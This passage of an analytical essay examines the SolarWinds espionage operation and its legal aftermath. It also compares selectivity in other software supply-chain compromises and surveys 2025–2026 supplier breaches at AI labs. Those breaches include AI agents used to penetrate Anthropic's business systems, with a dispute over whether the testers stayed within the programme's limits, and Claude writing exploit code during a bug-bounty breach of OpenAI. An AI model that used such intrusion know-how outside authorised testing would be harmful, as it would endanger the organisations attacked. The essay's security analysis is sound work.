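The complaint also contained a new account of how the operators got in. In June 2018 a network engineer had warned that employees could connect to the company's private network from devices it did not manage. He later explained that an intruder using that weakness could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleged that the operators used it in January 2019 with stolen credentials, though it accepted that they might have entered earlier by another route. Nobody has explained how the operators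 got the credentials, so this account is consistent with SolarWinds' statement that it never established how they first got in.

On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case. He ruled that the law on internal accounting controls covers a company's financial transactions, not weaknesses in its network or code. He also rejected the claims about SolarWinds' announcement of the attack, which the SEC had called misleading because it left out the earlier reports from the agency and Palo Alto Networks. He thought the SEC was judging an early statement with hindsight. SolarWinds had misclassified the two reports internally, but he did not consider that enough to show a systemic failure.

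Only claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website survived, as Prager and Sarlitto (2024) explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*. The statement described SolarWinds' access controls and password rules. The judge found these descriptions, "as pled", misleading "by a wide margin", according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*. "As pled" matters because at that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

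Evidence gathered afterwards weakened the SEC's position. In 2025 the SEC agreed in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its products for security during the period in question. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe this as a shift in the company's favour. The admission addressed access and passwords, the central issues in the surviving claims.

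In July 2025 the SEC and the defendants told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The defendants paid nothing and accepted no conditions except to give up any claims of their own over the lawsuit. The SEC wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it made the decision "in the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods noted in *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) that the parties did not explain what had changed since July. SolarWinds called the outcome a "welcome vindication", The Record reported.

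The outcome vindicated SolarWinds on the fraud charges in the sense that the SEC never proved them and now cannot. It did not establish that SolarWinds had been secure, because the lawsuit concerned what the company told investors, and a company can have poor security without deceiving anyone about it. The agreed facts show that SolarWinds had these practices, but not that it followed them everywhere. NPR reported that a researcher had found the password "solarwinds123" for a company server on a public message board. Brown said the password belonged to a file-transfer site and had nothing to do with the attack. He may well be right, but the password policy evidently did not cover that site.

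No court decided whether the operators entered through the weakness the engineer described, or whether fixing it would have kept them out. The SEC thought "straightforward steps" would have remedied the weaknesses the operators exploited. But Volexity had twice removed the same group from the think tank, and each time the group came back by a different route.

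## Why so few were chosen: rival explanations and comparable cases

The operators had a way into thousands of networks but went further in about a hundred. There are three common explanations. They may have feared that each further intrusion would expose the others. They may have had too few skilled people, since each intrusion requires work by hand inside the network. Or they may have held back to stay within the kind of spying that governments tolerate from one another.

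Potential victims need to know why so few were chosen because the reason affects what would make the number rise. If the spy agency is short of staff, it will enter more networks once it can hire or automate. If it mainly fears discovery, extra staff will make less difference, but it might take whatever it can reach if it expects to be caught anyway. If it is deliberately showing restraint, that could end in the next diplomatic crisis.

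### What each explanation predicts

If the need for secrecy limited the number of victims, we would expect the operators to have closed the backdoors they did not want, kept the others quiet, and become more reluctant to add victims as they collected valuable ones. We would also expect them to have dropped this caution whenever they had little to lose from being discovered.

If the operators had been short of staff, they would have set promising networks aside for later, returned to them as people became free, and made some mistakes while sorting a long list. They would have had no reason to give up access to a network they might want next year.

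Operators showing restraint would have tried not to harm organisations that didn't interest them. They would have avoided hospitals and similar places, and behaved much the same whether or not anyone was likely to catch them.

The SVR may also have wanted only about a hundred organisations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022), the printed record of the February 2021 hearing, Mandia said the group targets specific people "almost like they have collection requirements", which are lists of the information an agency's superiors have asked for. An agency with a short list would look selective even with unlimited staff and no fear of discovery. But SolarWinds' customers included much of the American government and most of the country's largest companies, and a Russian intelligence service would presumably have liked to read the email of more than a hundred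 of them, so something other than a lack of interest probably limited the number.

### The shut-down order, the delays and the mistakes

The staffing explanation does not easily explain the shut-down order, which ended access that an overworked team could have kept for later. The operators also took only three days to reject the company whose exchange Netresec decoded. This suggests they had no long backlog, although rejecting a company by its name takes little work, and any staff shortage may have begun only after the operators were inside victims' networks.

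In *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, Alperovitch and Ward (2021) wrote that the operators sent the order to 99% of their potential victims. They thought it unlikely that the operators did this "out of the goodness of their hearts" and attributed it to secrecy, because an intruder who exploits fewer networks is more likely to stay hidden in them. The explanation is convincing, but the 99% is probably too high. Netresec estimated that the operators never selected a similar share of the backdoors, but many of those may have stayed in their default waiting state without receiving the order. It is unclear how many received it.

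Restraint would also explain the shut-downs and the accompanying attempt to restore security settings, but so would a spy's wish to keep anyone from noticing the missing protection.

The long delays between check-ins are consistent with secrecy, because they made the backdoor harder to detect, and with a shortage of staff, because they kept organisations available for later. They are less consistent with restraint, because operators who had decided to leave most customers alone had no need to keep access to them for months.

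The timing of the selections is harder to interpret. Nearly all the selections in the public logs fall within about ten weeks, from mid-May to late July 2020. If the logs are representative and the true total was around 90, the operators were selecting roughly eight networks a week and could have selected another 150 by December at that rate. They evidently slowed down instead, though they still selected Palo Alto Networks in late September. By August the team may have been fully occupied with the networks it had already entered, or it may have had so much to lose that few new targets were worth the risk.

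Mistakes such as choosing the window maker are the best evidence for a shortage of staff. Looking up the company's name would have taken a minute, and a careful operator who thought opening a second channel was risky should have done it. Restraint explains the choice even less well, because the operators opened a channel into a private company that had no intelligence value. Still, only one or two of the 23 names in the public logs look like errors of this kind, so the operators can't have sorted the list very carelessly.

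### How many people the operators had

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the company had analysed all the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. If that is right, there were at least ten engineers for each of roughly a hundred victims, and it is hard to believe that a shortage of engineers kept the number of victims so low.

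Smith didn't explain how Microsoft estimated the number of people from the engineering steps, and the figure is surprisingly large for a backdoor of about 4,000 lines and a set of loaders that the operators probably generated from templates. The figure also combines different kinds of work. When the United States imposed sanctions in April 2021, the White House said that six Russian technology companies had supplied the SVR and other intelligence agencies with expertise, tools and infrastructure. The SVR could therefore get engineering help from outside, but it would have had more trouble finding people it trusted to move around inside a foreign ministry's network and recognise which documents mattered.

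Secrecy also used up staff, because separate servers and tools for each victim made every additional network more expensive to enter. The two limits can be combined in a simple rule. Suppose a network is worth *v* to the operators and costs *c* in staff time. Entering it adds a probability *p* that somebody discovers the whole operation, and the operators would then lose future access worth *L*. Entering the network makes sense only if

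*v* > *c* + *pL*.

Early on, *L* is small, so even a merely interesting network may be worth entering. As the operators gain access to better networks, *L* grows and they should become more selective, which may be why they selected fewer targets after July. Cheaper labour, including AI agents, lowers *c* but does not remove *pL*.

### When discovery no longer matters

By the same rule, operators who are about to lose their access anyway should stop being selective, because *L* falls to almost nothing. Something very similar happened in a different operation a few weeks after the SolarWinds disclosure.

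In early 2021 Chinese hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Alperovitch and Ward believe this began as limited espionage. By their account, the hackers learned in late February that Microsoft was about to release a fix. The hackers then scanned practically the whole internet and broke into every vulnerable server they could find before deciding which were useful. Their staff could hardly have grown in those few days, so the likeliest reason they abandoned any earlier restraint is that they no longer had a secret to protect.

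The Exchange hackers worked for a different country, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the SVR. But the SVR's own behaviour changed in a similar way. In its mass campaign of password guessing and deceptive emails in 2021, its hackers lost very little if one attempt was discovered, and they showed no restraint in how many they made.

Mandia similarly testified that the Orion operators seemed "more concerned about operational security than mission accomplished" and that the group tended to disappear once a victim detected it. The second claim is too simple, since they came back to the think tank twice and kept trying to get back into Microsoft.

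Meg King of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, offers the most hopeful view of restraint. In *Potential U.S. Response to the SolarWinds Hack*, she suggested that the limited scope of the Russian operation, compared with the Chinese one, might mean that earlier efforts at deterrence had worked. That is possible, but the two operations also differed in their methods, their targets and how close they were to discovery. Restraint would also explain why nobody has reported sabotage in the networks the operators entered, but so would a spy's wish to keep reading the victim's email.

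Secrecy therefore explains the most. A shortage of people able to do the work by hand probably contributed, and it explains the mistakes better than secrecy does. Restraint may have played some part in orders that outsiders have never seen, but self-interest can also explain all the behaviour that restraint explains.

### Five other vendor compromises

Other attackers with different employers and aims have used trusted vendors in much the same way. If they were also selective, the SVR's particular habits are less likely to explain why it chose so few victims.

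In 2017 attackers hid a backdoor in CCleaner, a popular free program for cleaning up personal computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Protecting the Software Supply Chain* (2017), the backdoor waited ten minutes, checked that it had administrator rights, and sent the attackers the computer's name, domain, installed software and running programs. It then waited for a second malicious program. This profile was much fuller than SUNBURST's first report, so attackers using it would have been less likely to misidentify a victim. Avast, which had recently bought CCleaner's maker, found that about 2.27 million computers had received the altered version and 40 had received the second program. CrowdStrike thought the real targets were in the technology sector.

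The attackers who tampered with updates from the computer maker ASUS in 2018 chose their victims in advance. Their malware compared the address of each computer's network card with a built-in list of more than 600 and went further only if it found a match, so it did not open other computers to the attackers. The disadvantage was that Kaspersky could extract the list from the malware after discovering the operation. The Orion operators avoided this risk by keeping their choice of targets out of the malware.

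3CX makes telephone software for businesses. In 2023, hackers whom investigators link to North Korea tampered with its desktop program. Kaspersky found another backdoor on fewer than ten machines. The hackers were especially interested in cryptocurrency companies.

An operation in 2025 targeted users of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports that in June attackers broke into the company hosting the editor's update system. The host's maintenance work ended their direct access in September, but they still had working credentials. They used these to redirect some update traffic until 2 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks*. The host also said the attackers had shown no interest in its other customers on the same server.

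Kaspersky saw the malicious updates reach about a dozen machines. The machines belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam and individuals in three countries. The attackers changed their tools and delivery methods about once a month. Rapid7 attributed the operation with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-aligned group that has been spying since at least 2009.

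The most detailed recent case is DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images (copies of whole discs stored as files). From 8 April 2026 its official website distributed signed installers that contained a backdoor. Kaspersky (2026) saw several thousand attempts to infect its customers, in more than 100 countries. Most machines received only a program that collected information about them. About a dozen, in government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations, received a simple backdoor. One organisation, an educational institution in Russia, received a more capable one.

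| Product | Installations | Selected | How the attackers chose | Suspected actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (2020) | Up to 18,000 organisations | About 100 organisations | From domain names and security products that the backdoor reported | SVR, Russia |
| CCleaner (2017) | About 2.27 million computers | 40 computers | From a detailed profile of each computer, with a preference for technology companies | Possibly Aurora Panda, a Chinese group |
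| ASUS updates (2018, exposed 2019) | At least 57,000 computers among Kaspersky's customers, perhaps a million in all | More than 600 network-card addresses | From a list built into the malware | Barium, a group thought to be Chinese |
| 3CX (2023) | Unknown; the company had about 600,000 business customers | Fewer than ten machines seen by Kaspersky | After infection, with an interest in cryptocurrency companies | Hackers linked to North Korea |
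| Notepad++ updates (2025) | Unknown; the attackers redirected only some update traffic | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky | Before delivery, by redirecting particular users | Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-aligned group |
| DAEMON Tools (2026) | Several thousand infection attempts seen by Kaspersky | About a dozen machines, one of which received a fuller backdoor | From a profile of each machine | Unknown; the code contained Chinese text |

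The percentages are not worth comparing closely, because some entries count computers and others count organisations, and several cover only one security company's customers. The CCleaner attackers picked about one computer in 57,000, whereas the Orion operators picked about one organisation in 180. This 300-fold difference does not measure how selective each group was, because a free program for home users reaches far more people who are of no interest to a spy.

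The absolute numbers are more informative. The attackers selected between a handful and several hundred targets each time, whether the altered software had reached thousands of computers or millions. If they had chosen a fixed share of those computers, the totals would have varied much more. A limit on staff or acceptable risk would produce numbers like these, as would a short list of wanted victims.

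In the DAEMON Tools case, Kaspersky concluded that a person had probably typed the attackers' commands, because one contained a misspelled file name and another was missing a letter. Kaspersky noted that these errors would keep the backdoor from starting. If the attackers were typing commands separately for a dozen machines, they would have needed many more people to do the same for thousands.

These cases also weaken the argument for restraint. The 3CX hackers were after cryptocurrency and had no reason to care about the accepted limits of espionage, yet they were as selective as any of the spies. Kaspersky could not tell whether the people behind the DAEMON Tools operation were spies or criminals seeking rich victims. A small number of second-stage infections shows that the attackers wanted something in particular, but not that they worked for a state.

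### Whether selectivity is typical

Some operations through vendors are not selective. In 2017, Russian military intelligence spread NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, destroying data around the world and causing billions of dollars in damage. The cases in the table are also a small, deliberately chosen sample; Kaspersky investigated four vendor compromises in roughly the first four months of 2026 alone. Among operations that look like espionage, a broad first stage followed by a narrow second one seems common, but half a dozen examples are too few to calculate a reliable rate.

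The sample is skewed because it contains only detected operations. Early discovery can make attackers look more selective than they meant to be. Kaspersky found the altered DAEMON Tools installers after about a month, which it compared to the time taken to detect the 3CX compromise. The DAEMON Tools attackers may have picked a dozen machines as a start and intended to pick hundreds. This is less of a concern for Orion, where the operators had about nine months after the first release, or for Notepad++, where the attackers had about half a year.

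Undetected operations were probably even smaller, because each additional victim is another chance of discovery. Kaspersky thought the Notepad++ attackers had delivered their malware to so few users partly to avoid losing access to the update system. An operation that sends a malicious update to three people without good security teams might never be discovered. The absence of such cases from the record would make selectivity look less common than it is.

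Security companies also see mainly attacks on their own customers. Kaspersky saw a dozen Notepad++ victims, but the real total could be several times as high. Kaspersky has many customers in Russia, which may help explain why so many of the DAEMON Tools victims were there.

### Ordinary espionage or something worse

Some American politicians called the SolarWinds operation an act of war, as Russia Matters' *Debate* (2021) reported. Most specialists accepted that the operators were spying, but disagreed about whether other governments should tolerate the way they had done it.

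Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, and Ward wrote that the Russian operation was "highly targeted and even quite responsible". The operators had limited themselves to a small number of networks, worked carefully and destroyed nothing. In their view, American agencies would have been proud of it and had done something similar. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to foreign militaries and diplomats, and the National Security Agency spent decades weakening its products. Alperovitch and Ward recommended that the United States respond with the usual measures against spying, such as arrests and expulsions, and thought that anything harsher would be hypocritical.

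Smith took the opposite view from the first week. In a December 2020 post for Microsoft, he called the operation reckless rather than "espionage as usual", because it had endangered the whole economy's software supply to help one intelligence agency. He told the senators that tampering with updates was like tampering with a public health service, since hospitals, roads and airports all rely on software that needs updates. According to TechTarget, Neuberger called the operation "more than a single incident of espionage" because it could have become disruptive.

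Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides describe different stages of the operation. Mandia testified that the backdoor went "indiscriminately" to the 17,000 or so companies that downloaded it, which gave the operators a way in, and that they then selected which companies to enter. Smith was describing the first stage and Alperovitch and Ward the second, and both sides are right about the stage they describe. Smith also conceded in his December post that the operators had followed up in a "narrower and more focused fashion".

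Commentators still disagree about whether a careful second stage makes up for a careless first one. The answer depends partly on whether SUNBURST harmed organisations the operators left alone. It did a little harm by disabling some security products before the operators had chosen anyone, so Smith's image of a burglar who turns off every alarm in the city was partly literal. Every exposed organisation also had to investigate and clean up, whether or not it interested the SVR.

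The operators could also have chosen a narrower first stage. The ASUS attackers built a list of targets into their malware, and the Notepad++ attackers sent their update only to particular users. The Orion operators may not have been able to send their update selectively, because they are only known to have controlled the build and not the downloads. But SUNBURST already contained a list of domains to avoid, and they could have added a list of domains they wanted. Leaving that list out kept their targets secret, but the same concern for secrecy that kept the second stage small thereby gave thousands of other organisations a working backdoor.

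### Whether potential disruption counts

The White House relied heavily on what the operators could have done. An official said in April 2021 that the SVR had been able to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, similarly said at the February hearing that the intrusion could have been "exponentially worse".

Replying in his own opening statement, Senator Rubio agreed that an operation on this scale could have caused chaos if the operators had wanted it to, but said that "those are not the facts that are in front of us". He said everything known by then pointed to a successful intelligence operation, and asked his colleagues to be careful with the word "attack".

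*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules for how states should conduct such operations and offers a more technical reply. It points out that spies and saboteurs often get into a network and move through it in the same way, with the same tools. The difference may become visible only when they start copying data or breaking things. If the ability to disrupt were enough to make an intrusion unacceptable, nearly all spying on computer networks would be unacceptable, including America's.

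The White House can answer that scale matters, because an intruder with thousands of backdoors could damage many organisations at once, not just one ministry. Officials also had Russia's record in mind. This answer is reasonable, though the operators had reduced the danger wherever they shut a backdoor down. Defenders in December 2020 could not know which backdoors had been shut down, so they were right to prepare for the worst. But that uncertainty justifies an emergency response better than it justifies a harsh judgement of what the operators did.

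### Proposed rules

Warner asked whether governments should treat software patches as they treat hospitals and ambulances in wartime, and agree not to interfere with them. In written testimony, Smith asked the United States and its allies to declare "indiscriminate and disproportionate" supply-chain attacks off limits. He argued that if enough people stopped trusting updates, the damage would spread well beyond the organisations spies had targeted.

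Adams and colleagues doubt that a general ban on supply-chain hacking could work, because it would be technically ambiguous and impossible to enforce, and Russia and China would have no reason to think that the United States would comply. The Crypto AG operation gives both countries some grounds for suspicion, but it is an imperfect precedent. Crypto AG's customers were largely governments whose messages the CIA wanted to read, whereas most of Orion's customers were of no interest to the SVR. An agency could therefore defend an operation like Crypto AG and still reject one like the Orion compromise.

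Instead of a ban, Adams and colleagues propose judging separate parts of an operation by how much unintended harm they risk. They call the SolarWinds operation "somewhat responsible". Their standards, applied to what is known about it, give a mixed result:

- Test tools before using them. The operators did this well, as their trial run in autumn 2019 shows.
- Avoid indiscriminate targeting. They met this standard in the second stage and not in the first.
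- Keep forbidden targets, such as hospitals, out of every step of the operation. SUNBURST avoided SolarWinds' own networks and test networks, but the published analyses describe no similar protection for hospitals or power companies.
- Limit automation. SUNBURST did not spread by itself from one computer to another, and the operators could shut it down.
- Lock backdoors against criminals and other outsiders. The operators did better than the Exchange hackers, who left behind backdoors with easily guessed passwords. But SUNBURST obeyed whoever controlled the answers to its lookups, and someone with worse intentions than the defenders who disabled it might have used the same weakness.

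Adams and colleagues also want political leaders to approve and supervise operations, and to keep logs of what the operators do. Outsiders can't tell whether the SVR does any of this.

This proposal is similar to Smith's in that both would rule out indiscriminate operations. Smith considers everyone who received the backdoor, while Adams and colleagues give more weight to the people against whom the operators used it. Their approach is practical in that a spy agency might accept it, because careful targeting usually serves the agency's own interests. But it would require little change from the SVR, which already had good reasons to keep the second stage small. A rule that required a narrower first stage would constrain the operators more and do more to protect the other 17,900 customers.

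Alperovitch and Ward also fear that if the United States punishes a measured operation too severely, its adversaries will have no reason to be measured next time. But by their own account, the operators turned off most of their backdoors to avoid discovery, and they would have the same reason to do so again however the United States responded. The argument is stronger for cases like Exchange, in which the hackers had already lost their secrecy and only the fear of punishment might have stopped them from breaking into everything they could reach.

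In April 2021 the United States went further than Alperovitch and Ward had recommended. It expelled ten Russian officials, a common response to spying, but it also sanctioned the six technology companies and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds directly. American officials tied these measures to interference in the 2020 election as well as to the SolarWinds operation, so the size of the package does not show how seriously they took the spying by itself.

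## Vendor breaches that have reached frontier AI labs

In six incidents made public between November 2025 and November 2026, an outsider used a supplier or shared software to reach something belonging to a frontier AI lab or a company close to one. Four involved OpenAI, one involved Anthropic, and one involved Cursor, a maker of coding tools whose owner also runs an AI lab. Nobody is known to have taken a frontier lab's model weights in any of them.

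### Anthropic's business software

On 26 October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

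Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the agents never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. That wording doesn't specify how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing, so its assurance about weights and code presumably rests on its own logs.

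Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find. But *Стартап взломал Anthropic с помощью ИИ-агентов за 12 часов*, an article by Герцен in the Russian magazine Profil, reported that Anthropic accused the startup of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. The test still counts as authorised research, although the companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within the programme's limits.

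Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the products were defective or Anthropic had set them up badly. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the software before Anthropic received it, the way the SVR tampered with Orion. Cathedral also started with a target and looked for a supplier's product that would let it in, whereas the Orion operators started with a supplier and picked among its customers.

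### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models on its own computers for other companies, has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruders had read keys and tokens that some customers had stored with Fireworks for testing models.

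In a second intrusion, on 23 October, hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, they used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines.

Fireworks reported more damage over time, as many victims did after SolarWinds. It first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). On 9 November it reported that the intruders had reached billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and "incomplete model weights". It had found no evidence that they saw customers' prompts or the models' answers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The company blamed a well-known, financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models, but has not explained how the group first obtained credentials.

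Uber, Notion and Cursor have each traced an incident to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. On 7 October, the intruders used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. Fireworks had found the misuse a day earlier but did not warn Uber until 9 October. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

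Cursor is the customer with the closest link to a frontier lab. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, took effect on 14 August 2026. SpaceX's AI division makes the Grok models. *SpaceX完成对AI软件Cursor的并购，交易规模达600亿美元！* (卜) reports that the division had already launched Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor in July.

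Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that intruders obtained a key Cursor had given Fireworks for a storage area where the two companies shared data. The storage held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A few records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the intruders got into some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code and customer support emails.

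On 29 October the intruders used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the marketplace where Cursor's users get add-ons. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor took it down. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy sent the intruders details of each computer and its user and tried to set up lasting remote access. The attempt at remote access usually failed, partly because of errors in the code.

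This somewhat resembles SUNBURST, since the code came from a source that users trusted and reported where it was installed. But the intruders were far less careful than the SVR. They put faulty code in a product that thousands of programmers use, and lost access to it within a day.

The breach reached a subsidiary of a company that owns a frontier lab. Cursor says the intruders did not reach its production systems, the code it ships to users, Grok Bot (SpaceX's AI agent product) or any of the AI division's other products. Anthropic was involved only because the intruders copied its extension. Cursor said that Anthropic had not published the tampered version and that the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. On the available evidence, the breach affected other AI companies and a lab's sister company, but not a lab's own models or internal systems. This could change, because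 Fireworks notified affected customers privately and some may not have come forward.

The incomplete weights are the loss most relevant to model theft, and Fireworks has not named their owners. Fireworks mainly sells access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the files may have been versions adapted by customers. Cursor used Fireworks for training as well as inference, but Cursor's list of what the intruders reached does not include weights.

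### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

In July 2026 Hacktron, a three-person security company, got into some of OpenAI's internal systems while taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The breach became public on 17 September. Jungco (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that it depended on both a supplier's product and a mistake by OpenAI.

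OpenAI's public forum ran on Discourse, software made by another company. 吕 (2026) reported in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that researchers found a flaw in Discourse and had Anthropic's Claude write code to exploit it. An older version of Claude failed, but one released that evening succeeded by the next day. On the forum's server, the researchers found login tokens, which prove that a user has already signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on services unrelated to the forum.

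The researchers could read some files in OpenAI's main internal code repository through one employee's ChatGPT account. The repository contains much of the code behind OpenAI's algorithms and software but no model weights. The researchers also submitted a proposed change to the code to prove that they could, then stopped and reported what they had found.

OpenAI described the access as limited reading and changing of code, not a wholesale copy. It identified two separate problems: the flaw in Discourse and an error in its own single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several services. It restricted what forum logins could do, revoked the affected tokens and paid Hacktron $6,500. According to Yicai, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, which uncovered more serious problems.

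The flaw in Discourse alone would have given an intruder access only to a forum server. OpenAI's own error made it a route to source code, so the supplier was only partly at fault. Proposing a change to OpenAI's software is also far from sabotaging it, because other programmers can see the change and would normally have to accept it. At SolarWinds, the SVR avoided the risk of being noticed this way by not altering the code in the repository.

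### Earlier incidents at OpenAI

Mixpanel, which OpenAI paid to analyse how people used part of its website, discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported some of Mixpanel's data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers among the data that may have been exported. OpenAI said that nobody had entered its own systems and that the export contained no conversations, passwords or keys.

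Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the attack. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. In December, OpenAI clarified that the data covered some ChatGPT users as well as customers of its developer platform. It did not name the attacker. A list of a lab's customers would be useful to criminals or spies sending deceptive emails.

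The next two cases involved open-source packages, free code that programmers build into their own products. Axios is a library that helps programs communicate over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of one of its maintainers and published two malicious versions. TechInformed reported that these were available for about three hours, and cited Google figures that the two release lines normally get more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. At that rate, the two lines would get about 3 million downloads in three hours. Probably far fewer systems were infected, since many keep using an older version.

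One of the affected systems, part of OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps, automatically downloaded and ran a malicious version. This is the closest technical parallel to SolarWinds among the six incidents, because the malicious code ran on a system with access to OpenAI's signing certificate. Anyone who copied the certificate could have made a fake app look like OpenAI's, although they would still have had to persuade people to install it.

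OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, because of the order and timing of the steps. OpenAI replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or reached user data. It also admitted a mistake in the setup, which did not specify a fixed version or a minimum waiting period for new packages. Even a one-day wait would have kept the compromised package out.

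Paganini (2026) reported in *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group that Google describes as financially motivated. *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, gives two reasons. The attackers used an updated version of a backdoor the group had used before, and their control servers overlapped with the group's. This is decent technical evidence, and unlike most of the claims in these cases, it comes from a company that was not the victim.

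Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed that malicious code in TanStack, a second open-source library, had run on two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could use, and took "only limited credential material". The repositories included the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers took the certificates, but it replaced them and found no sign of misuse.

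After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing controls that would have blocked the new TanStack package, but these two computers had not yet received them. OpenAI did not name the attackers. *OpenAI Just Got Hit by a Supply Chain Attack*, a blog post, says that researchers linked similar attacks to a group called TeamPCP but that the attribution was uncertain. This evidence does not establish who attacked OpenAI.

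TeamPCP had already attacked several other tools in March, including LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect their software to AI models. Datadog, a monitoring company, judged with reasonable confidence that the group was not involved in the Axios attack. If that is right, at least two groups were tampering with programmers' tools that month.

### Who was responsible

| Made public | Supplier or dependency | AI company | What the outsiders reached, as reported | Actor |
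|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Mixpanel, web analytics | OpenAI | User profile data held by Mixpanel | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Axios, an open-source library | OpenAI | A process for signing Mac apps | State-linked (North Korea), with a financial motive |
| May 2026 | TanStack, an open-source library | OpenAI | Some credentials from internal code repositories | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Discourse, forum software | OpenAI | Part of the main internal code repository | Authorised research |
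| October 2026 | Business software from unnamed suppliers | Anthropic | Sales, HR and IT systems | Authorised research, with a dispute over its limits |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, inference | Cursor, owned by SpaceX | Archived code, support data and the extension marketplace | Criminal, according to Fireworks |

A state-linked group can serve its government without spying for it, and North Korean hackers often do so by stealing money. Nothing public suggests that UNC1069 wanted OpenAI in particular. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes the company as one of many organisations affected. The malicious version went to any system that requested it during those three hours. The group may still have sorted its victims afterwards, as the Orion operators did, and OpenAI's case may have ended before any second stage.

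The researchers at Hacktron and Cathedral are the only people known to have singled out a frontier lab as a target. They also went further into the labs' internal systems than the other outsiders in the table are known to have gone. Their work is good evidence that a hostile intruder could have entered through suppliers' software, but not that one has tried. Neither team reached model weights, though each stopped early or lost its access.

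### Whether a state has taken weights through a supplier

No state is publicly known to have used a supplier to single out an AI lab and steal its model weights. A state-linked actor carried out the Axios attack, but it is not known to have singled out a lab, and no weights were stolen. The Fireworks breach involved weights of some kind, but the intruders were apparently criminals and the weights belonged to unnamed customers.

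The absence of a known case is weak evidence about recent operations. If someone began sending a backdoor to AI labs after about March 2026 and hid it for as long as the SVR hid SUNBURST, the public would not know about it by December. The SVR's operators probably first entered SolarWinds almost two years before the compromise became public. With that delay, any operation that began after January 2025 would also still be unknown. All six incidents described here began after that date, but they became public because they were easy to notice or because researchers wanted to publicize them.

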